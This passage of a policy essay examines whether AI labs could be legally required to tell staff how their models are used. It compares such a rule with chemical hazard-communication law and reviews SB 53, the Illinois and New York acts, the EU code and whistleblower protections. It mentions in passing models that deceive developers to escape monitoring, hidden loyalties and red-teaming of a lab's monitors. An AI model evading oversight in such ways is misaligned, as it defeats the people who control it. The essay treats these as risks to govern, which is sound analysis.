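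xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal distinguished between making a company report to the government and making it speak directly to the public, and put the California law in the second group. Laws of that kind generally face strict scrutiny unless they regulate commercial speech. Bernal thought this one probably did, because it gives people information about a product they might use. The judge therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and said it "strained credulity" to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data. But there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is not enough for an injunction.

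xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague because it does not define words such as "dataset". Bernal was unimpressed, since xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard arguments on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. xAI told the appeals judges that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answered that the company still had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

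The published summaries suggest that companies can comply without revealing much. Popular AI describes OpenAI's summary as grouping its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. If California accepts that level of detail, the public will learn very little from the law, though companies will also lose very little by complying.

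### Facts, other people's conduct and opinions

The Ninth Circuit hinted at its thinking on 9 November when it ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. Like the xAI appeal, the case concerned only a temporary block. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges divided the requirements in a way that would matter for AI.

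Judges let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They treated the reports as commercial speech and found that the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because investors need accurate figures.

The judges blocked a requirement that companies report emissions by suppliers, customers and others in the same chain of business. They did not regard statements about third parties' conduct as commercial speech, so they applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to collect the figures from others or estimate them, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden.

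The judges also blocked a law requiring companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Such reports call for predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject, and the judges distinguished these from historical facts about a company's own emissions.

### How a confidential rule for AI staff would probably fare

No court seems to have ruled on a law that requires AI companies to tell their employees, in confidence, how models are used. Any prediction of how courts would treat such a law has to rest on cases about other products and other audiences.

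A lab could probably show at least that it has property at stake. The modern trade secret laws that Bernal applied could cover a confidential customer contract, even though the older *Restatement* definition in OSHA's rule excludes the terms of a secret bid.

The lab would have more trouble showing that the government had taken this property. If employees had to sign confidentiality agreements, the lab could still keep the information from rivals, so the economic impact should be small. The lab might answer that engineers often move to competitors, and xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025. But labs already trust engineers with code and training methods, which would be worth more to a rival than knowing that a certain agency is a customer. A law that covered only new uses of a model would be even easier to defend, because the lab would know the conditions before it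 agreed to each use.

The defence against a takings claim has two weak points. First, most AI staff who want this information fear harm to other people, so lawmakers could not simply reuse the health reasons for chemical disclosure. They would need to show how informed employees reduce a specific danger, or risk the scepticism that Massachusetts met in *Reilly*. Second, the United States has no equivalent of pesticide registration for AI models, so the lab would get little in return for its secret. Congress could come closer to *Monsanto* by making disclosure to staff a condition of government contracts, which a lab could decline.

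A free speech challenge is the greater risk, because it is unclear which test a court would apply. Bernal treated the disclosures required by the training data law as commercial speech because they inform people about a transaction they might enter. Employment is also a transaction, and Sofia Liguori's resignation from DeepMind suggests that what a model is used for can affect whether an engineer wants the job. A judge might accept that disclosures to employees are commercial speech too, or might say that commercial speech is meant for customers and apply strict scrutiny. Confidentiality helps less against this challenge than against a property claim, because the company is still being made to speak, but it would make the rule easier to defend as no broader than necessary.

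Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the climate case, whether a disclosure rule survives could depend on what the lab must disclose. A list of the lab's internal deployments, or the terms of a contract it has signed, resembles a report of its own emissions. A duty to find out and report what the Pentagon does with Gemini looks more like the blocked rule on other companies' emissions, and a duty to assess whether a use threatens democracy looks like the blocked risk reports. The rule most likely to survive would therefore cover only facts the lab already has.

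If a lab did win on a property claim alone, it might get only money. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a company cannot stop the government from using its trade secret if it can sue for compensation. The lab would then have to prove how much it lost from disclosing the secret to the engineers working on it.

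## What do present AI laws let lab staff learn and report?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for them. These rules require companies to give information to regulators and the public, and they protect some employees who report a danger. But none of them seems to entitle an ordinary engineer to be told who uses the company's models, or for what.

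### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak duties to share it with governments. Confidentiality agreements often stopped employees from warning outsiders. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

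The signatories asked companies to promise four things:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee had earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

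Speaking out could be expensive. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the new whistleblower laws, OpenAI at first made Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on complying with a non-disparagement agreement, but Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, still criticised the company.

All four promises are about what employees may do with information they already have, which made sense for people who had already seen things that alarmed them. The Google staff who objected to the Pentagon agreement in 2026 had a different problem, because they relied on news reports to learn what their employer was doing. Lawmakers have mostly worked on the problem raised in the 2024 letter.

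### What California makes companies disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The law requires some disclosures to the public and others to the state.

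A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, and ensures its staff follow the procedures. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

When a company releases a new model, it must publish a report that gives the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and, if the company is large, a summary of its risk assessments. But a company could probably describe the intended uses as "coding, research and writing" without naming any customers. The duty applies only when the company makes the model available to somebody else, so a model kept inside the company needs no report.

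The state gets more information about internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This requirement comes closest to the disclosure about internal deployment that Davidson and colleagues recommended. But the Office must limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 does not require the company to show them to its employees.

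SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Somewhat similarly, a chemical data sheet must state when an ingredient is a trade secret. But a chemical manufacturer must always disclose the hazards, whatever else it withholds. SB 53 sets no such minimum, so a company could redact the description of a risk if necessary to protect one of the listed interests. The law also has no equivalent of the painter's written request for the name of a secret ingredient.

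No official has to approve a redaction. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes a defective document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As with OSHA's trade secret rule, an unjustified claim can stand until somebody notices it, and an employee is often best placed to do so.

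### Which employees and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning employees, but not contractors, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour clearly qualifies. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning probably doesn't, though Gantt points out that the boundary is unclear.

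A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company can't use a contract to prevent these reports, but it can still use one to stop the employee from telling a journalist, or a colleague who has no authority over the problem.

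The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
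- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of what the Google staff feared falls outside this definition. Mass surveillance can do a lot of harm without injuring 50 people in one incident. More importantly, the definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency. So although the law had been in force for nearly four months when Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon, it gave Google's Californian engineers no right to hear about the agreement and little protection if they wanted to report it.

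The coup scenario fits a little better, but not well. A group could seize power without killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. A model with a hidden loyalty might count as evading its developer's control. But if it was loyal to the chief executive, the company's lawyers could argue that the developer was controlling it.

Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. According to a comparison of the new laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the general law protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal statute, including SB 53. An engineer on Gemini could therefore tell the attorney general that Google had published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the engineer would need to point to a broken law, and an alarming use of the model may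 be legal.

Covered employees who suffer retaliation are better placed than Whirlpool's maintenance workers were. They can ask a court for an order protecting them while the case continues, and for legal fees if they win. Once an employee has shown that retaliation for a report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

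### A notice on the wall

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed this requirement despite criticising the law's protections overall. The right to report is more useful when staff know they have it, but the notice doesn't tell them about any actual danger. If OSHA had taken this approach to solvents, employers would have to post a notice about the right to complain but wouldn't have to label the drums.

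Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not get the report about them. That exception would matter in a coup, because the person under suspicion might run the company.

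The monthly update is probably the clearest right to information that SB 53 gives any employee, but it goes only to employees who already knew enough to raise a concern.

It is too early to say how much staff use these channels. The attorney general's first yearly summary of employee reports, with names removed, is due from January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR, it is much like SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services, while California normally allows 15 days.

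Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but companies have until January 2028 to comply with its rules on frameworks and audits. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the confidential summaries about internal use and the grounds for redaction.

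The main addition is an independent audit. Every year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of published documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. To protect its secrets, the company may make the auditor read this material on its premises, restrict note-taking and demand confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

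METR describes this as a check on procedure, because the auditor has to decide whether the company followed the required steps, not whether its models are safe. Canada's experience with data sheets suggests that such a check could miss the more serious problems. Its screening officers found nearly all the trade secret claims valid, while its scientists found faults in nearly all the data sheets. An AI auditor who confirms that a risk assessment exists may likewise be able to say little about its quality.

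The audit could still help check secrecy. The auditor must judge whether the company has complied with the whole section on frameworks and reports, and that section allows only necessary redactions. Read literally, this requires the auditor to consider whether the company has hidden too much, which is one of the jobs Davidson and colleagues wanted auditors to do. In California, that question comes up only after somebody complains.

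Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state each year. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but includes nothing about what its models do.

Staff in Illinois have wider protection for reporting. The state's general Whistleblower Act covers any employee who reports a practice to a government agency in the good-faith belief that it poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The practice doesn't have to be illegal or meet the definition of catastrophic risk, and the employee doesn't need to work on safety. The Illinois General Assembly has now added a ban on retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose violations of the new AI law. It did not specify whom they may tell, so METR thinks the ban may protect an employee who goes to the press.

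An engineer in Illinois who learned of a dangerous but lawful use might therefore be able to report it safely, while an engineer in the same job might not be able to in California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in some other way. In August 2026, the European AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties.

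Under the Code, as METR summarises it, companies must give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. The report covers the model's capabilities and intended operation, and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The public gets partly redacted summaries, and only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Companies must remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. The Code encourages companies to explain the safety framework to staff, but doesn't require it.

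Two other provisions come closer to a right to know. Companies must give the people responsible for managing systemic risks (the large-scale dangers that the Code covers) appropriate access to information. People who evaluate a model should also have adequate information, which may include its system prompt and model spec. Of all these rules, this second provision comes closest to requiring a company to tell staff how it instructs its models.

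Even so, the words "appropriate" and "may" leave the company a lot of discretion, and the information goes to specialists so that they can do their jobs. OSHA's 1983 rule similarly reserved the names of secret chemicals for health professionals, until the Third Circuit objected that many workers had no such professional to ask. An engineer at an AI lab probably has a safety team to ask, but the Code doesn't require the team to answer.

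Employees whose contracts come under EU law also have enforceable protection against retaliation through the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. This protection would not normally cover DeepMind's London staff, since the UK has left the EU.

### Giving a trade secret to an official

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, but it also protects some disclosures by whistleblowers. A person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

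Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that does. An employer cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee it did not notify in this way.

The immunity would let a Google engineer show California's attorney general the redacted part of a framework as evidence that the published part was misleading. It works much like the clause that lets the painter give OSHA the name of a secret additive without the manufacturer's permission.

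The Act wouldn't help an engineer who wanted to tell the press, a union or a worried colleague, or who objected to a legal use. It also doesn't cover classified information, which falls under separate laws. It expressly does not excuse unlawful access to material, so an engineer who broke into a restricted folder to find out what a model was doing could still be liable. Unlike the painter, who has a legal procedure for getting the additive's name, the engineer has no legal procedure for getting information before deciding whether to report anything.

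### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect far more people than SB 53. According to Gantt, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size in any industry. They could report security flaws that might let someone steal a model, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

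Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a chatbot is contributing to psychotic episodes in its users. That would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under California law, but it would count as a danger to public health under Grassley's bill. The bill might also help an engineer worried about a military use, although the engineer would still have to show a specific danger and not just a moral objection.

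Congress does not appear to have passed Grassley's bill, since members of the House were still putting whistleblower protections into a different draft in June 2026. As Gantt describes it, the bill is about reporting and would not require a company to tell its staff anything about how customers use its models.

### Does federal law override the state laws?

Congress has not yet overridden the three state laws, though several proposals would. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could override all three laws on advanced models. The draft also included its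 own whistleblower protections for staff, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

In July the sponsors followed it with a more limited bill, the FRONTIER Act. After seven weeks of comments, they had narrowed the part that overrides state law, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require published frameworks and yearly audits. Licensed organisations would also have to review the very largest developers and judge whether they were keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. These reviews would go further than Illinois's procedural audit. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

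Senators have been negotiating an AI bill of their own. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Three days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard may follow.

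A federal law that replaced the state protections with weaker ones could leave staff worse off. When OSHA's standard displaced state rules on telling factory workers about chemicals, those workers at least gained a federal right to labels, data sheets and training. None of the federal AI proposals is known to give staff a comparable right.

### What companies have promised their own staff

Some companies have gone further than the law requires. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, employees could ask for a summary of a model's test results and the company's safety advisers' recommendations, though OpenAI could hold back highly sensitive details. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to give most of its staff summaries of its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, and to give a smaller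 group fuller versions.

These are exceptions because staff could learn something without first suspecting a problem. But the promises covered what a model could do and how well the company had protected it, not who was using it or for what. They resemble a safety data sheet on toluene more than a record of how much toluene was in the air.

SB 53 may make such promises enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Any employee in California who reported a violation to the state would have legal protection. So if a company promised in its framework to give staff a list of the model's internal uses, it would apparently create a right to know that the state could enforce without new legislation.

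This idea has two difficulties. First, SB 53 defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. A promise to tell staff about internal uses that could cause a catastrophe would fit that definition, but a promise to tell them about every government customer might not be enforceable. Second, a company could later remove the promise. If that counted as a material change, the company would have to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so staff would at least learn that they had lost the right.

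## What would a lab have to tell its staff under a rule modelled on chemical law?

Under such a rule, a lab would have to tell its staff, without being asked, which models it uses, who uses them and for what, and what instructions it has given the models. Nobody seems to have drafted such a rule, so this version is a guess at what would work. But researchers have worked out in some detail what labs should disclose about internal deployment, mostly to people other than staff.

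### What researchers want labs to disclose

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks at industries in which the government regulates a dangerous product before anyone sells it. It finds one precedent in the rules on new chemicals. A company that makes only small quantities of a new chemical for research can skip the usual notice to EPA, but it must warn the people working with the chemical of any health risk it has reason to suspect.

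That exemption, EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024), requires the company to review information it already has, such as reports of bad reactions, warnings from suppliers and test data. It can warn people with a label, a notice on the wall, a letter or any other method that informs them adequately. A contained laboratory that follows prudent practices doesn't have to do the review.

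A lab with an unreleased model is in a similar position, since its employees encounter the product before anyone else does. Stix and colleagues recommend that labs share information with government agencies and with staff who have access to internal models. Those staff would get a system card, which describes a model's capabilities and the safety work done on it, and a usage policy, which sets out who may use the model and on what conditions. The reasoning is that people who use a model every day may still not know about its dangerous capabilities or how the company plans to use it elsewhere.

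However, the same proposal would restrict access to those who need it, and its list of recipients leaves out staff without access. Telling only people with access works for a chemical, because someone who never enters the room can't inhale it. It works less well against a small group using AI to gather power in secret, which is one of the two dangers that Stix and colleagues most want to prevent, because the staff whom the group shuts out are the ones who need to be told. A usage policy also covers only what people may do with a model, which can differ from what they are doing.

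Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, are more specific about content. They list questions for labs to answer in four categories:

- capabilities, such as how internal models differ from public ones and what share of the lab's internal computing they use;
- usage, such as what kinds of tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
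- safety mitigations, such as how the lab monitors its models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring;
- governance, such as which uses the lab forbids, how it responds to worrying behaviour, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

They give a reason for each category. For example, the longer a model works unsupervised, the more damage an accident could do, and a list of who has access shows whether a few people control the most powerful systems. They accept that the answers could reveal research plans to competitors, expose weak points in the safeguards or embarrass the company. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and auditors in confidence.

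Ordinary employees are not among the intended readers. The paper mentions staff mainly as board members and safety teams, who would gain some assurance that the company takes safety seriously. It also picks four disclosures for labs to make first, and none would reveal who is using a model or for what. That is reasonable if the main worry is a model escaping its developer's control, but it leaves out what the Google staff wanted to know in April. A rule for staff could use most of the questions on this list, but it would need to order them differently and require labs to send the answers to different people.

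### Translating the chemical duties

A lab would have to classify each model much as a manufacturer classifies its paint thinner, by what it can do and which kinds of requests the lab has stopped it from refusing. This approach carries over well, except that OSHA doesn't require manufacturers to test anything. The maker of a toluene thinner can rely on decades of published studies, but nobody outside a lab has studied its newest internal model. Without a duty to test, the lab could honestly report that it knew of no hazards. Stix and colleagues recommend tests before internal use, and want researchers to develop "coup evaluations" to measure whether a model can and would help someone seize power.

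The lab would also have to classify each use, which is harder. Toxicologists have criteria for liver damage, but there are no agreed criteria for damage to democracy, and courts may be hostile to a law that makes companies state opinions on the subject. It would be simpler to require a use record whenever certain facts are present. A use record is a written entry telling staff what a model is used for, by whom, and with which safeguards. The triggers might be that:

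- the client is a government, an army or a police force;
- the lab has removed some of the model's refusals;
- only a few senior people can use the model;
- the model monitors people or tries to influence them;
- the model trains or supervises other models.

An executive can argue for months about whether a use is dangerous, but not about whether the client is a government.

The label would become a short notice that appears whenever someone opens the model, listing its version, the refusals it lacks, its permitted users and a contact. This would take little effort. Under the text of the standard on ILPI's site, hazards that arise only from a chemical reaction during use must go on the data sheet but can be left off the drum's label. Labs could similarly describe the model in the notice and its use in the record.

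But a label is less useful on a model than on a drum, because engineers without permission to open the model never see it. A better precedent for them is the list of hazardous chemicals that every contractor must keep as part of its written programme. A lab could keep a register of its models and their recorded uses, and let staff read it whether or not they can use the models.

The safety data sheet would become two documents, a system card and a use record. The system card is the closer match because it describes the model in general, and labs already write system cards for the models they release. The use record is more like a painter's air monitoring results because it covers what is happening in one workplace. It should still borrow the data sheet's fixed headings. A manufacturer that finds no relevant information for a heading must mark the sheet to show this, and a lab should do the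 same in the use record. Otherwise, a blank beside "refusals removed" could mean that the lab had removed none or that somebody hadn't filled in the form.

Training would need few changes. Just as painters learn to read a label and detect a leak, engineers would learn to read a record and spot a use that has no record. The signs might include a large block of computing time that nobody can account for, or a request, with no stated purpose, to remove a model's refusals. Stix and colleagues suggest mandatory training before anyone gets access to an advanced internal model, but people without access would also need to learn how to spot unrecorded uses.

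Chemical law's deadlines for updates fit AI labs worst. A chemical manufacturer has three months to add a newly discovered hazard to the data sheet. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. That may be enough for regulators, but staff could reasonably expect the record before a new use begins, because a lab chooses its uses, while a manufacturer has to wait for somebody to discover a hazard. Chemical law itself gives employers no three-month allowance to train workers about a new kind of hazard.

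### A sample use record

Suppose a lab's executive office plans strategy for a government that the lab will not name, using a model with some refusals removed. The record might read as follows.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opened | 2 March, one day before first use |
| Reasons for this record | Government client; refusals removed; access limited to senior staff |
| Model | Internal version of the lab's most capable model, not released |
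| Users | Six people in the chief executive's office |
| Client | A national government (name withheld) |
| Purpose | Planning how the client could keep ports and power stations running during a general strike, including forecasts of what unions and opposition parties will do |
| Instructions | Carry out any lawful request from the six users |
| Refusals removed | Profiling named politicians and union leaders; planning police operations against protests |
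| Refusals kept | Weapons design; cyberattacks |
| Autonomy | Works for up to 12 hours between human checks; cannot send messages or spend money |
| Computing power | About 3% of the lab's internal use |
| Safeguards | The lab logs every session; an automated monitor sends alerts to the chief of staff |
| Approved by | The chief executive |
| Not known to the lab | Whether the client acts on the advice |
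| Withheld | The client's name and the text of the contract, under a confidentiality clause |
| Next review | On any change, or by 31 May |

This could be ordinary contingency planning, since any government wants to keep the power on during a strike, or it could be preparation for crushing an opposition. The record doesn't show which, but it gives staff enough to see a problem and ask good questions without knowing the client's name. The engineer who removed the refusals may have been told that the special version was for safety testing. Someone else may notice that the monitor's alerts go to the chief of staff, who is one of the six users.

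Under the existing proposals, most staff would never learn any of this. Charnock and colleagues cover models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the lab's own research, development or infrastructure, which doesn't seem to include strategy for a client. Stix and colleagues would cover a model kept inside the company, but among the staff, only those with access would receive the system card and usage policy, and in this example those six people already know what the model is for.

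The lab could also write a much less informative record without lying. "Strategic analysis for an external partner" would accurately describe this use without alarming anyone. Manufacturers had similar freedom with their data sheets until OSHA imposed standard wording in 2012. A rule for labs would also need standard terms, at least for the type of client, the subject of the work and the refusals removed.

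Under chemical law, a painter need not label a spray gun emptied during the same shift. This exception should not carry over to AI labs, because the record is for people other than the model's users. Otherwise, the executive office could argue that it needs no record because all six users know what they are doing with the model.

### The danger is mostly to other people

The Hazard Communication Standard exists to protect the people it informs. OSHA justified the 1994 version by the workplace illnesses and injuries it would prevent, and EPA's research exemption also requires warning the people who handle a substance about its health risks. The six executives' model is unlikely to injure an engineer at the lab, and if it hurts anyone, it will probably be strikers in another country.

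This objection is legally correct. OSHA could not simply add language models to its list of hazards. It might be able to act on an AI system that endangered the lab's own workers, but a general rule would need a new statute from Congress or a state.

It is less convincing as a reason to have no rule. New Jersey told firefighters and police what was in a factory partly so that they could protect other people. AI staff could also protect others, because they are among the few who might recognise a dangerous use early enough to object. California and Illinois already rely on employees to do this when they protect those who report dangers to the public. Staff also have their own reason to know, because how the company's technology is used may decide whether they stay, as it did for Sofia Liguori.

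The different purpose would change who gets the information. Chemical law covers workers who may be exposed to a chemical. A rule for labs could cover people who help to build, test, secure or run the models, because they contribute to the use and are best placed to notice a false record. It would include many engineers who never work on the version in question, but not canteen staff.

### A model's uses change daily

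Toluene will be as flammable next year as it is today, but a model's uses change with the text people type into it. The same model can write a press release in the morning and plan a police operation in the afternoon, so a record of its uses might be out of date before anyone read it.

Chemical law has had a milder version of this problem, because customers heat, spray and mix products in ways that create new hazards. In *Attachment A* to its paperwork estimates for the 2024 revision, OSHA explained that it had reworded the duty to classify partly to separate the hazards of a chemical as shipped from those that arise when customers use it. Manufacturers have to consider foreseeable reactions, but they don't have to track what each customer does with the product.

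Labs could likewise record the purpose they have approved, without listing every prompt. They would need a new entry only when something important changed, such as the client, the purpose, the users, which refusals are removed or how long the model works alone. Similarly, EPA's research exemption lets a company experiment on a new chemical under lighter rules, but the company generally loses the exemption if it uses any amount for another commercial purpose. If a lab built a model for safety testing and left out its refusals, it would need a new record before lending the model to the executive office.

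This deals with planned changes but not gradual ones. The six executives might start by asking about ports and power stations, and a month later ask which judges would support emergency powers. Each request would differ only slightly from the one before, so the users might never decide that the purpose had changed. Automated monitoring could compare their requests with the stated purpose, but the alerts would have to go to somebody outside the office.

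Charnock and colleagues admit that nobody has yet defined a "significant change" well, and they warn that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports or get them wrong. So the objection is partly right. A use record would be a fairly good guide to what the lab had authorised, but a less reliable guide to what happened on a given day.

### The lab would be describing itself

In chemical law, the company that classifies a product is often not the one whose workers use it. A contractor who buys paint thinner wants an accurate data sheet, partly because a sick painter costs money. But an AI lab that uses its own model is both manufacturer and employer. In the worst case, the people who approve the record pose the danger it is supposed to reveal.

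EPA's research exemption has the same weakness. The company reviews its own evidence, decides whether there is a risk, and is responsible for making the warning adequate. That may be tolerable when the likely failings are carelessness and optimism, but a chief executive planning a coup would have a much stronger motive to mislead.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a lab's reports, but think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators could later hold them to what they wrote. This is plausible for a company that expects to be dealing with the same regulator in five years, but the prospect of being held to account later would not deter someone who expects to control the government by then.

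A better answer is to have someone other than the executives control the record. Stix and colleagues propose an oversight board, preferably of outside experts, which would decide whether the lab could use a model internally and then write the usage policy. The board could also approve use records and receive the monitor's alerts. Stix and colleagues concede that a board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, and cite OpenAI's former board as an example.

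Outside inspectors could check some of the entries. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These arrangements were voluntary, and the researchers could have done little if the companies had refused to cooperate.

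Staff can check records too, because each of them sees a different part of the business. The people who allocate computing power would know whether the executive office was using 3% of it or 30%. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows. If that guess is right, a false record would be hard to sustain. But Buck also notes that labs already restrict some information to certain staff, and expects the leading company to become more secretive as AI speeds up its research, which is when a false record would do the most harm.

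This is the strongest objection, and no form of record keeping fully resolves it. A rule could make lying riskier by requiring a named person to sign each record and punishing false ones, but it would still depend on somebody noticing the lie. It would work better when a company merely stays quiet, as when Google failed to tell its staff about a Pentagon agreement that it readily confirmed to the press.

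### Too many records

A lab with thousands of employees may use its models for many purposes at once. If each purpose needed its own record, staff would soon stop reading the records, much as many workers struggled with technical data sheets. An executive could then hide the strike project among 5,000 entries about debugging code.

Most uses would not need their own record, though. Chemical manufacturers can write one data sheet for a family of similar mixtures, and an employer can organise its sheets by process if that makes more sense than listing each substance. A lab could likewise cover all its routine coding assistance in one entry. Uses that met one of the triggers, such as a government client or missing refusals, would need separate entries. Otherwise, the lab could hide the strike project under "office support".

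Writing the records should also be manageable. Charnock and colleagues expect the main burden of their own scheme to come at the start, when a lab must list its internal models and set up a way of reporting. If a lab can't produce that list, trying to do so would reveal a problem worth knowing about.

Every painter who sprays the thinner needs to understand its hazards, because it could harm any of them. The danger from a lab's AI is mostly to people other than its staff, so not every employee has to read the use records. A record can be effective if one person out of a thousand reads it, sees something wrong and raises it with the others. Some staff will follow the register closely out of interest, and a union or safety team could assign somebody to do it. The lab could also let people sign up for alerts, so that an engineer worried about surveillance gets an email about new records on that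 subject and can ignore the rest.

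## How would such a rule protect a lab's legitimate secrets?

A lab could keep most of its secrets under a procedure like the one that lets a painter ask for the name of a hidden ingredient. All staff would see the use record, and an employee with a good reason could ask in writing for the details left out. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar protections for reports to regulators and auditors, but they don't describe how an employee could ask for more. The procedure below is therefore a guess at what would work.

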